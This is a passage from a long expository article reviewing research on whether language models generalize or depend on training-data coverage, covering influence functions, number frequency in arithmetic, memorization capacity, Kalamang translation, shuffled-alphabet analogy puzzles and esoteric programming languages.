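The sample of 5 million documents was only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this allows the opposite conclusion, that the models may have relied on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the models would hardly need rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication. These are good arguments that the sample didn't miss everything important, but they can't show how the sampled documents would rank against the rest.

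The calculation also left out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The answers came from fine-tuned models, but the team estimated only the influence of pretraining data. Neither model had the long training on checkable problems that reasoning models get, so the results may not apply to current systems.

To check the method, the team fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required arithmetic. They then removed 2,000 of the questions and trained it again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed questions at random and 38% when they removed those estimated to be most influential. It was 43% when they chose the questions with a simpler method that ignores the Hessian. The estimates therefore identified data that affected accuracy, but the test covered only fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and the model sees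 it last.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on pretraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions traced it back to the removed sentences. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that came from the removed set, taking the best result among three versions of the method.

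| What the removed sentences contained | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% |
| Words such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. If the method has the same weakness on larger models, Ruis and colleagues' figures of 55% and 30% may be too low, and the actual contrast with reasoning questions may be larger. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained their largest models on just 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained each one only once, and influence estimates can vary between training runs.

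Even accurate influence estimates can be misleading, because influence functions consider one document at a time. If a thousand pages explain slopes, removing any one of them will barely change the model, but removing all of them might leave it unable to answer questions about slopes. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the method can miss such group effects. Low influence per document could therefore mean either that a model depends less on coverage when it reasons or that the procedure is so well covered that no single document matters.

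### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Ruis and colleagues' results seem to conflict with an earlier, widely cited finding. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the model GPT-J, and then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24, the more common number.

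The paper measured the effect as the gap in accuracy between problems with the most common tenth of the numbers and problems with the least common tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right, with a gap of 78 points, and 88% of addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. When the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap was still about 40 points with two worked examples, but it disappeared with eight. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

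The two results may be compatible, because a model could depend on familiar numbers while learning a procedure and much less afterward. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was bad at multiplication, while Ruis and colleagues chose problems their models could reliably solve.

Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and the gap has other possible explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the uneven frequency of numbers as a cause of weak arithmetic, but it also notes that small and round numbers dominate ordinary text. Those numbers are the easiest to multiply. The comparison between 23 and 24 mostly avoids this problem, but it is only one pair.

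Even if frequency does cause the gap, the model need not be recalling stored products. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) shows that a number's value can be read almost perfectly from a model's internal vector for it. Imprecision in these vectors explained a large part of the errors in simple arithmetic. Perhaps models learn less precise vectors for rarer numbers. A sound procedure would then give wrong answers because its inputs were slightly off. Nobody has shown that this happened in GPT-J.

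In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed that such correlations can be misleading. They trained small models on strings of symbols from randomly built generators. In the usual analysis, they let each generator run freely, counted how often a symbol appeared, and compared that count with how well a model learned to predict the symbol. In a second analysis, they controlled the sampling so that the symbol appeared a set number of times, whichever generator they used.

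The two analyses gave opposite results when the symbol was rare. In the first, the models' errors increased as the symbol became more common, up to about 250 appearances. In the second, errors fell as appearances increased. Generators that rarely produced the symbol also tended to be easier to learn, so the first trend reflected how the researchers had sampled their data rather than the effect of frequency.

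This means that a correlation between frequency and accuracy can be larger or smaller than the actual effect of frequency, or even in the opposite direction. The result doesn't show that frequency is unimportant, because more examples did help once the researchers controlled for the generator. It also doesn't refute Razeghi and colleagues, since artificial strings are very different from the Pile.

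For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) selected the 20% of a web dataset whose word frequencies best matched those of seven benchmarks, mostly on common sense and school science. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this selection scored 61.9% on those benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for one trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. On four other benchmarks, the difference was under one point and within the normal variation between runs. The gain hardly changed when the team dropped test items that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, so copied questions don't explain it.

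Training on text that matches the words of a test can therefore raise scores on it, as the coverage view predicts. But the effect was small, and text with matching words probably also covers similar subjects. When Kim and colleagues compared whole datasets, word frequencies did not predict which dataset would produce the best score on MathQA, an arithmetic benchmark. To find out whether GPT-J was worse at multiplying by 23 because it had seen the number less often, researchers would need to train models on text that differs only in how often 23 appears.

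## How much a model can store

A language model is far smaller than its training data, so it can't have kept all of it. Defenders of the generalization view infer that it must have learned something more general. This argument would apply to every model, whereas retraining and tracing experiments show only how particular models used their data. Measurements of how much models can store support the premise, but the inference is weaker, because a model that can't store its whole training set could still store tens of thousands of novels or millions of templates.

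### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses purely by lookup. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever reply. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

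Block estimated that about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations are possible in an hour, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what "intelligence" means.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logical point but asks how long such a machine could last in the real universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 200 words a minute, that makes about 16.7 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table with M bits of storage can cover at most this many seconds:

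t = log₂(M) / 16.7

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorizing machine could last in a Turing test with several sizes of memory. With a memory the size of the universe, storing one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space, it would last 37 seconds. Signals would take far too long to cross that memory, and allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a memory one mile in radius, at a more realistic density, the machine would last less than six seconds.

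Any machine that can talk sensibly for longer, on whatever the judge brings up, must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber notes that his reply only defeats Block's argument against the test and doesn't prove that passing it is enough for intelligence.

### Measuring memorization in bits

To apply the argument to language models, we need to know how much they can store. Counting the training passages a model can recite isn't enough, because it may produce text it never stored. If a model answers that 2¹⁰⁰ is 1267650600228229401496703205376, for example, it may have memorized the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of information in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). Generalization is the information a model holds about the process that produced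 its data, such as the rules of English or arithmetic. Unintended memorization is the information it holds about the particular dataset beyond that.

They measure both through compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a program can use the model to encode that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1 in 8 takes three bits. A second model, the reference, stands in for general knowledge of the data. Then:

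unintended memorization = (bits needed with the reference alone) − (bits needed with the reference and the trained model)

Suppose a reference model needs 50 bits to encode a sentence, and a model that trained on the sentence needs 10. The trained model has then memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model predicts the sentence well only because it has learned English, the reference model will need about as few bits, and the difference will be close to zero.

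To measure how much a model can hold at most, the team trained models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. Any compression had to come from memorization. The models used the GPT-2 design and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits. Across sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, although each parameter was stored as a 16-bit number. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

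The team then used web text, where general patterns do help. As the training set approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, the model quickly got better at predicting new text and memorized less of each passage. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks room to store each passage separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalization. With the largest training sets, models could still complete some training passages word for word, but no more often than passages they had never seen.

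A model can also generalize when it has enough room to memorize its training data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to divide in a number system that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Each model saw half of the possible problems. Many of the smaller models learned to solve the other half as quickly as the half they trained on, even though they could have memorized all their training answers. Larger models memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye propose that training tends to reach whichever solution takes less time, and that memorizing speeds up more than generalizing as models grow. In their experiments, the model size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing roughly predicted the size at which the delay began. So the fact that a model has learned a general procedure doesn't show that it lacked room to memorize.

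### Why estimates of capacity differ

Other researchers have mostly found lower capacities. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random strings of 0s and 1s, some of which appeared far more often than others. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies.

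| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter for one model | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short questions | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 0s and 1s | 0.5 to 1 |

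Some of the variation comes from the length of training, as the two rows for Allen-Zhu and Li suggest. The adapter study describes its figures as lower bounds because its training was short. It also did not count some partly learned sequences, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every bit saved. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of it correctly. All of these studies measured what models stored after a particular kind of training, and the models might have stored more with better training.

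Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity for this reason. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly and showed their models each invented fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly then grew exponentially with its width (the length of its internal vectors). The argument from size still holds, because no training method can make a file hold more information than it has bits. The models also had a vector for every person, place or thing in the facts, so this table of vectors grew along with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues count the table's parameters separately.

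### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the equal-practice experiment, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits. A token is about four bytes of text, so the training data is about 60 trillion bytes. If good compression reduces each byte to one bit, in line with Shieber's figure for English, the data would still take up 60 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity.

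Applying the figure of 3.6 to larger models is an extrapolation, because the largest models whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured directly had about 20 million parameters. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a related prediction about how reliably an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data. On a scale where 50 is guessing, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 for the largest model with three sizes of dataset, and measured 55, 71 and 96. These results indirectly support the estimate at that size.

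The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if all 16 bits in each parameter stored training text, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 128 billion bits, and the data would still be about 470 times larger than that. The gap is smaller for models with more parameters per training token. Llama 2 70B's 2 trillion training tokens are only about 32 times its estimated capacity. Most leading companies don't publish the size of their models, though *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate it from how many facts a model has stored.

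By Shieber's formula, a machine with 29 billion bits of stored conversations could converse for only about two seconds, or seven words. So a chatbot of this size can't be Block's machine or contain a copy of its training data. These limits refute only a version of the coverage view that neither Kambhampati nor Chollet holds.

### Room for templates

A template takes far less space than the problems it solves. A short function or about 60 words of instructions fits in 360 bytes, and the same 29 billion bits could hold ten million templates of that length, uncompressed. The template for the baker problem covers a million problems if each of its three numbers can range from 0 to 99. The model also has to store vocabulary, grammar and facts, but even a tenth of its capacity would hold a million templates.

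Block anticipated this reply. He suggested that a more practical version of his machine could combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", which would save memory without making the machine any smarter. Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to such a machine, because it only limits systems whose storage doubles with every extra bit of conversation.

Defenders of the generalization view can reply, as they do about the slope questions, that filling in a template correctly amounts to having learned a procedure. A compact procedure and a compact template take up about the same space, so measuring capacity can't settle the disagreement over which one a model has learned, or show how widely it applies.

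The argument from size also doesn't rule out a model memorizing benchmark answers or whole books. If a model needed 1,000 bits to recognize and answer each of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the whole benchmark would take up about one two-thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. An 80,000-word novel needs about 400,000 bits at five bits per word, so the model would have room for about 70,000 of them. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

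### Which details models keep

If a model can store only a small part of its data, it matters which part. Nguyen and colleagues gave their models 100,000 random strings and varied how often each appeared. To a good approximation, the models learned the strings in order of frequency, starting with the most common, until they ran out of capacity. They also got better at memorizing. When the team replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models learned the new ones in fewer presentations, and the largest one-layer model learned some after only one. A model can therefore also memorize a rare text exactly, although these strings were only 100 bits long.

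Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in commercial models. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, they asked 22 leading models for properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve in water. A good chemist can estimate such a value from a molecule's structure but generally can't get the third digit of a published measurement, because that digit is usually within the measurement error. They therefore checked whether models that got the first digits right also got the next ones more often than they would by guessing from the distribution of published values. On one dataset, one model's typical error was 0.02 units, although the measurements themselves are usually assumed to be uncertain by 0.6.

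The models recalled exact values mainly from five of the 12 datasets. The researchers searched three open collections of pretraining data and found that molecules in those five datasets tended to appear in more documents than molecules in the others. Across the 12 datasets, the number of documents correlated strongly (0.88) with the highest recall rate of any model. No model showed significant recall on the newest dataset, whose molecules didn't appear in any of the three collections. Twelve datasets is a small sample, and the open collections may differ from the companies' own training data, but we would expect this pattern if models keep exact details of material they see often.

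Recall also increased when the models reasoned for longer. Of the 264 combinations of model and dataset, 47 showed significant recall with minimal reasoning and 89 with more reasoning. The reason is mostly unknown, but for a toxicity dataset, the models converted units in their written reasoning. They may have recalled a published measurement and calculated the dataset's value from it. If so, the answer depended on both a stored fact and a procedure, and a test that classed it as only one of these would be wrong.

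Busch and colleagues also disguised the molecules in three datasets by replacing the characters in their chemical formulas and removing their names. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate of four models on all three original datasets but on none of the disguised ones. Part of the loss in accuracy must come from the missing chemical information, as with the renamed planning puzzles. The change in ranking suggests that the original scores partly measured which model remembered the most.

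### One network for rules and exceptions

English speakers turn "jump" into "jumped" by a rule but have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". Linguists and psychologists have long argued over whether this takes two mechanisms or one. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a single network can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions.

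In their model, each training example is a random point in a high-dimensional space, labeled +1 or −1. For most points, a fixed rule sets the label according to which side of a flat boundary the point is on. For the rest, which they call facts, a coin flip sets the label. The training data doesn't mark which points are facts. The network is then tested on recalling the labels of the facts it has seen and on applying the rule to new points.

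A simple linear network can't do well on both the rule and the facts. It can only draw one flat boundary, and the true boundary gets about half of the facts wrong because coin flips decided their labels. Shifting the boundary to fit more facts makes the network worse at the rule. Networks with many more parameters mostly avoid this trade-off. In one case, a tenth of the labels were facts, and the training set was so small that even the best possible method would get 20.1% of new points wrong. At their best settings, the larger networks came within a percentage point of that error rate. Over a wide range of settings, they recalled most of the facts while keeping their errors on new points low.

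A network can learn a rule and also memorize individual facts because one part of its representation follows the rule everywhere, while another part responds strongly only to inputs almost identical to a stored example. That second part can correct the prediction for the stored example with little effect on new points. How well a network does both depends on its design and on how strongly training penalizes large parameters, since the best setting for learning the rule can be worse for memorizing the facts.

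Farné and colleagues meant this as a minimal model, and a flat boundary is a much simpler rule than anything in language. They found a similar trade-off with real photographs, and deeper networks that learned their own representations reduced it further. Their result shows that finding memorized answers in a model is not evidence that it failed to learn the rule. It also complicates the idea that a model generalizes only when it has no room left to memorize, because here the extra room lets the network keep the exceptions without giving up the rule. The researchers could score memorization and rule learning separately because they knew which labels were random, but nobody has the equivalent information for web data.

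## Translating Kalamang and solving puzzles in invented alphabets

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can test the model on something the web hardly contains. Models had early success on two such tests, translating the endangered language Kalamang and solving letter puzzles that psychologists use to study analogy. Other researchers disputed what each success meant. In 2026, models' failure on tests in obscure programming languages led to a similar dispute.

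### A language and its grammar book

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article, adds that it isn't closely related to any widely spoken language, so a model can't rely on knowledge of a similar one. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a Kalamang translation benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the prompt materials are a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model then translates new sentences.

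The chrF metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main scores for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer's team reached 45.8 with a model that couldn't fit the whole book into its prompt, and a linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book, scored 59.1. Google concluded that the model learned to translate about as well as a person using the same materials. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* compared this claim to earlier headlines about machines matching human translators.

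The human comparison is weak. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences during the test. In Google's study, the person who rated the translations wasn't fluent in Kalamang and was also rating their own work.

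### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains both explanations and examples. In Kalamang, "bal" means dog, "sor" means fish and "na" means eat. An explanation might be that the ending "-at" marks the object of a verb, and an example might be a translated sentence about a dog eating a fish, with "sorat" as the word for fish.

Aycock and colleagues separated the examples, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the rest of the book by hand. They then gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model, and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account.

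| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. The team thinks the gain came from extra vocabulary. Across all prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and prompts with explanations did not score above this trend. This is only a correlation, but other results are consistent with it. A prompt with a few example sentences for each word of the test sentence, less than 1% of the book's length, scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang. A small translation model fine-tuned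 on the book's example sentences scored 34.2, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

Other models also gained little from the rest of the book. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on the original chrF scale with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that the Maverick model scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it.

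Still, the models did more than look up words. A program that replaced each word using a dictionary scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang, ten points less than Gemini with a word list. Gemini could also use some kinds of grammatical information. It labeled the parts of Kalamang words best when given the examples plus a list of the language's general features, such as its word order. Aycock and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to translation and don't claim that models can't learn from books.

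People may not learn much more from a grammar than models do. Shaw and colleagues gave a linguist a dictionary and a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, a language spoken by about 9.7 million people in central Africa. The linguist knew almost no Kanuri. The linguist and GPT-4.1 each translated 102 fairly complex English sentences, and judges compared the results with native speakers' translations. In the table, a score of 100 for accuracy or fluency would mean that the judges chose the linguist's or model's translations as often as the native speakers'.

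| Translator and materials | chrF | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and full grammar | 17.7 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and the grammar's example sentences | 19.2 | 29 | 15 |
| Linguist, dictionary and full grammar | 19.3 | 27 | 12 |

GPT-4.1's chrF score was clearly lower with the full grammar, but the differences in accuracy and fluency were within the margin of error, and there was only one linguist. Even so, if a trained person can't translate well from a grammar either, the model's failure to use the explanations is weak evidence that models have a special defect in how they learn. The low scores also suggest that the Kalamang results depended on easy sentences.

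The training data contained hardly any Kalamang vocabulary, so the prompt had to supply it. GPT-4.1 scored only 17.4 on Kalamang without any materials. The models could therefore use new words from a prompt, which is evidence against the idea that they can only reproduce their training data. A defender of the coverage view can answer that the score still depended on how much of the test the available text covered, with the prompt supplying the text that training data normally would.

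The benchmark is also increasingly at risk of leaking into training data. The grammar and thousands of translated sentences are online, and *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, omits sample questions to keep them out of future training data.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, proposed letter-string puzzles as a simple way to study analogy. The solver sees one string change into another and has to change a new string in the same way. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles.

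The training data probably contained such puzzles and certainly contained the alphabet, so Damian Hodel and Jevin West tried a shuffled alphabet in *Response* (2023). Their prompt gives all 26 letters in a new order, beginning "x y l k w b f z t n".

The table shows the same puzzle in both alphabets, with letters in the same positions.

| | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | f g h i becomes f g h j | b f z t becomes b f z n |
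| Question | What does u v w x become? | What does p d i c become? |
| Rule | Replace the last letter with the next one | Replace the last letter with the next one |
| Answer | u v w y | p d i s |

In the shuffled alphabet, n follows t and s follows c. A solver who reverted to the normal alphabet would answer "p d i d", and one who only copied the new letter would answer "p d i n".

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such variants counterfactual tasks and includes arithmetic in base 9 as another example. As with the renamed planning puzzles, a general procedure should still work after the change. The models in that study mostly did better than chance on the unusual versions but worse than on the usual ones, which suggests they relied partly on general procedures and partly on methods specific to the usual versions.

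Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested more than 250 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The contrast was smaller on harder puzzles, such as those where the new string is in reverse order. On puzzles with one such complication, people solved 36% and GPT-4 27%.

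### Was the difficulty counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet had added a second task. They argued that a model has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting, and language models were known to be bad at counting. A model might therefore fail the puzzle even if it could reason by analogy. Researchers call such side requirements auxiliary task demands, and also have to watch for them when testing young children or animals.

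To check this, the team tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule itself. It did about as well as people. It did equally well on a new shuffled alphabet, so it hadn't memorized the published puzzles.

Judging by the paper's error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which the rule involved neighboring letters, and 30 of 60 in which the rule skipped a letter. It failed all 20 puzzles that required replacing an out-of-sequence letter, but in 16 of them it applied a different rule that also fit the example, a kind of mistake people make too.

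Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To get from c to s, the solver only has to find c in the list and read the next letter. They had asked the models to do this. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time, but it still failed many of the puzzles.

Webb and colleagues' experiment also changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. The prompt for GPT-4 without code asked for only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles under better conditions, but it doesn't show that trouble with counting caused its failures without code.

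Lewis and Mitchell found another weakness that counting can't easily explain. Webb's team had also invented digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver uses the pattern to fill in the missing entry, always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing entry in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Solver | Original grids | Missing entry moved | Symbols for digits |
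|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original grids, which Webb and colleagues designed from scratch so that the web couldn't contain them. Its score hardly changed with unfamiliar symbols, so it wasn't relying on familiar sequences of digits. But its score dropped by 33 points when the gap moved, although it could identify where the gap was. This may be because a gap at the end turns the puzzle into ordinary text prediction, where the answer is whatever comes next. Webb's team could attribute the drop to an incidental demand of the new version, but a critic could equally say that the original version made the task artificially easy for a language model.

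### Newer models on similar tests

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites them as evidence that language models do much worse after small changes. But *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related test on which Claude 3, a model from the same period as GPT-4, matched people, though GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not.

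Reasoning models can work through a problem before answering, and unfamiliar names in the renamed planning puzzles hurt their scores much less than GPT-4's. Results on analogies are less clear. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models a text version of Raven's matrices, the visual pattern puzzles found in IQ tests. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 87% of the standard puzzles but only 17% of a harder set, which was close to guessing. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81% to 23%. The harder puzzles were longer, used a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing. The models may have failed to generalize the rules or handled the simulated uncertainty badly.

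### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

The clearest recent failure is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short programming problems in esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or experiments. The best models solved all 80 in Python. The table shows the best result by any model in the esoteric languages, using any of five prompting methods.

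| Language | What a program looks like | Public GitHub projects | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight single-character commands | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid that the program moves around in | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Chains of functions applied to functions | 25 | 1 |
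| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2 |

Every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. By contrast, in earlier work that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples raised a model's accuracy from 17% to 31% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. Examples in a prompt seem to help much more when they relate to something the model learned in training.

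Performance collapses when models have to solve the same problems, with the same reasoning, in a rare programming language. The coverage view predicts this, but the languages are also difficult by design. Python can add two numbers with a plus sign, while a Brainfuck program has to do it by repeatedly changing single memory cells by one. Someone who writes good Python would struggle with these languages too. The results also don't closely follow rarity, since models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer public projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a rare language that is as easy to use as Python.

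A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), tested models in four of the five languages with a different harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools. It reports that coding agents, models that can write and run programs as they work, adapted by writing programs that produce other programs (metaprogramming). For example, an agent could write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code. GPT-4 did something similar when it used code to turn unfamiliar letters into ordinary numbers.

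Both sides can cite this. The agent uses a familiar language to produce code in the unfamiliar one, so it still depends on what its training data covered. But the documentation doesn't include a translator from Python to Brainfuck, and writing one that works requires a correct understanding of the new language's rules. The low scores in *EsoLang-Bench* therefore show how models performed when they had to write the code directly, not that they can't program in an unfamiliar language.

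### New items and familiar kinds of task

Even if Kalamang is missing from a model's training data, a model that translates it successfully may be doing a familiar kind of task, because the web is full of sentences with translations, dictionaries and language lessons. Developers can also train models on the general skill of translating with reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, using 11 languages and varieties. Each prompt included dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. They then tested the model on Kalamang and four other languages that were not in this training or related to the languages that were.

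One version of the model learned to imitate correct translations. The other used reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for translations with higher chrF scores.

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 18 |
| Imitation | 60 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Imitation produced a better translator than reinforcement learning for the languages in the training data, but it made the model worse at other languages. Reinforcement learning improved translation in both groups. It taught the model something about using the material in a prompt that carried over to languages the model hadn't practiced, as the generalization view predicts. But a good score on Kalamang may then reflect practice on the same kind of task in other languages, even if the training data contains no Kalamang.

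Failure is just as hard to interpret, because almost any change that makes a test unfamiliar also makes it harder in some other way. Melanie Mitchell, who ran the alphabet study with Martha Lewis, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI researchers should adopt the control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals. She is mainly worried about models that succeed for the wrong reasons. Webb's team appeals to the same psychological tradition to argue the other side, and its main concern is that models may fail for the wrong reasons.

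Good controls can catch both. Asking GPT-4 for the next letter tested whether it understood the shuffled alphabet, and testing people on the same puzzles showed that the shuffling had not made the simplest ones much harder for them. Neither control can show whether a model was trained on similar puzzles. Ruling that out would take the kind of test Chollet asked for, one that is new to the developers too, and testers would have to keep inventing new ones as developers caught up.

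## The ARC-AGI puzzles from 2019 to 2026

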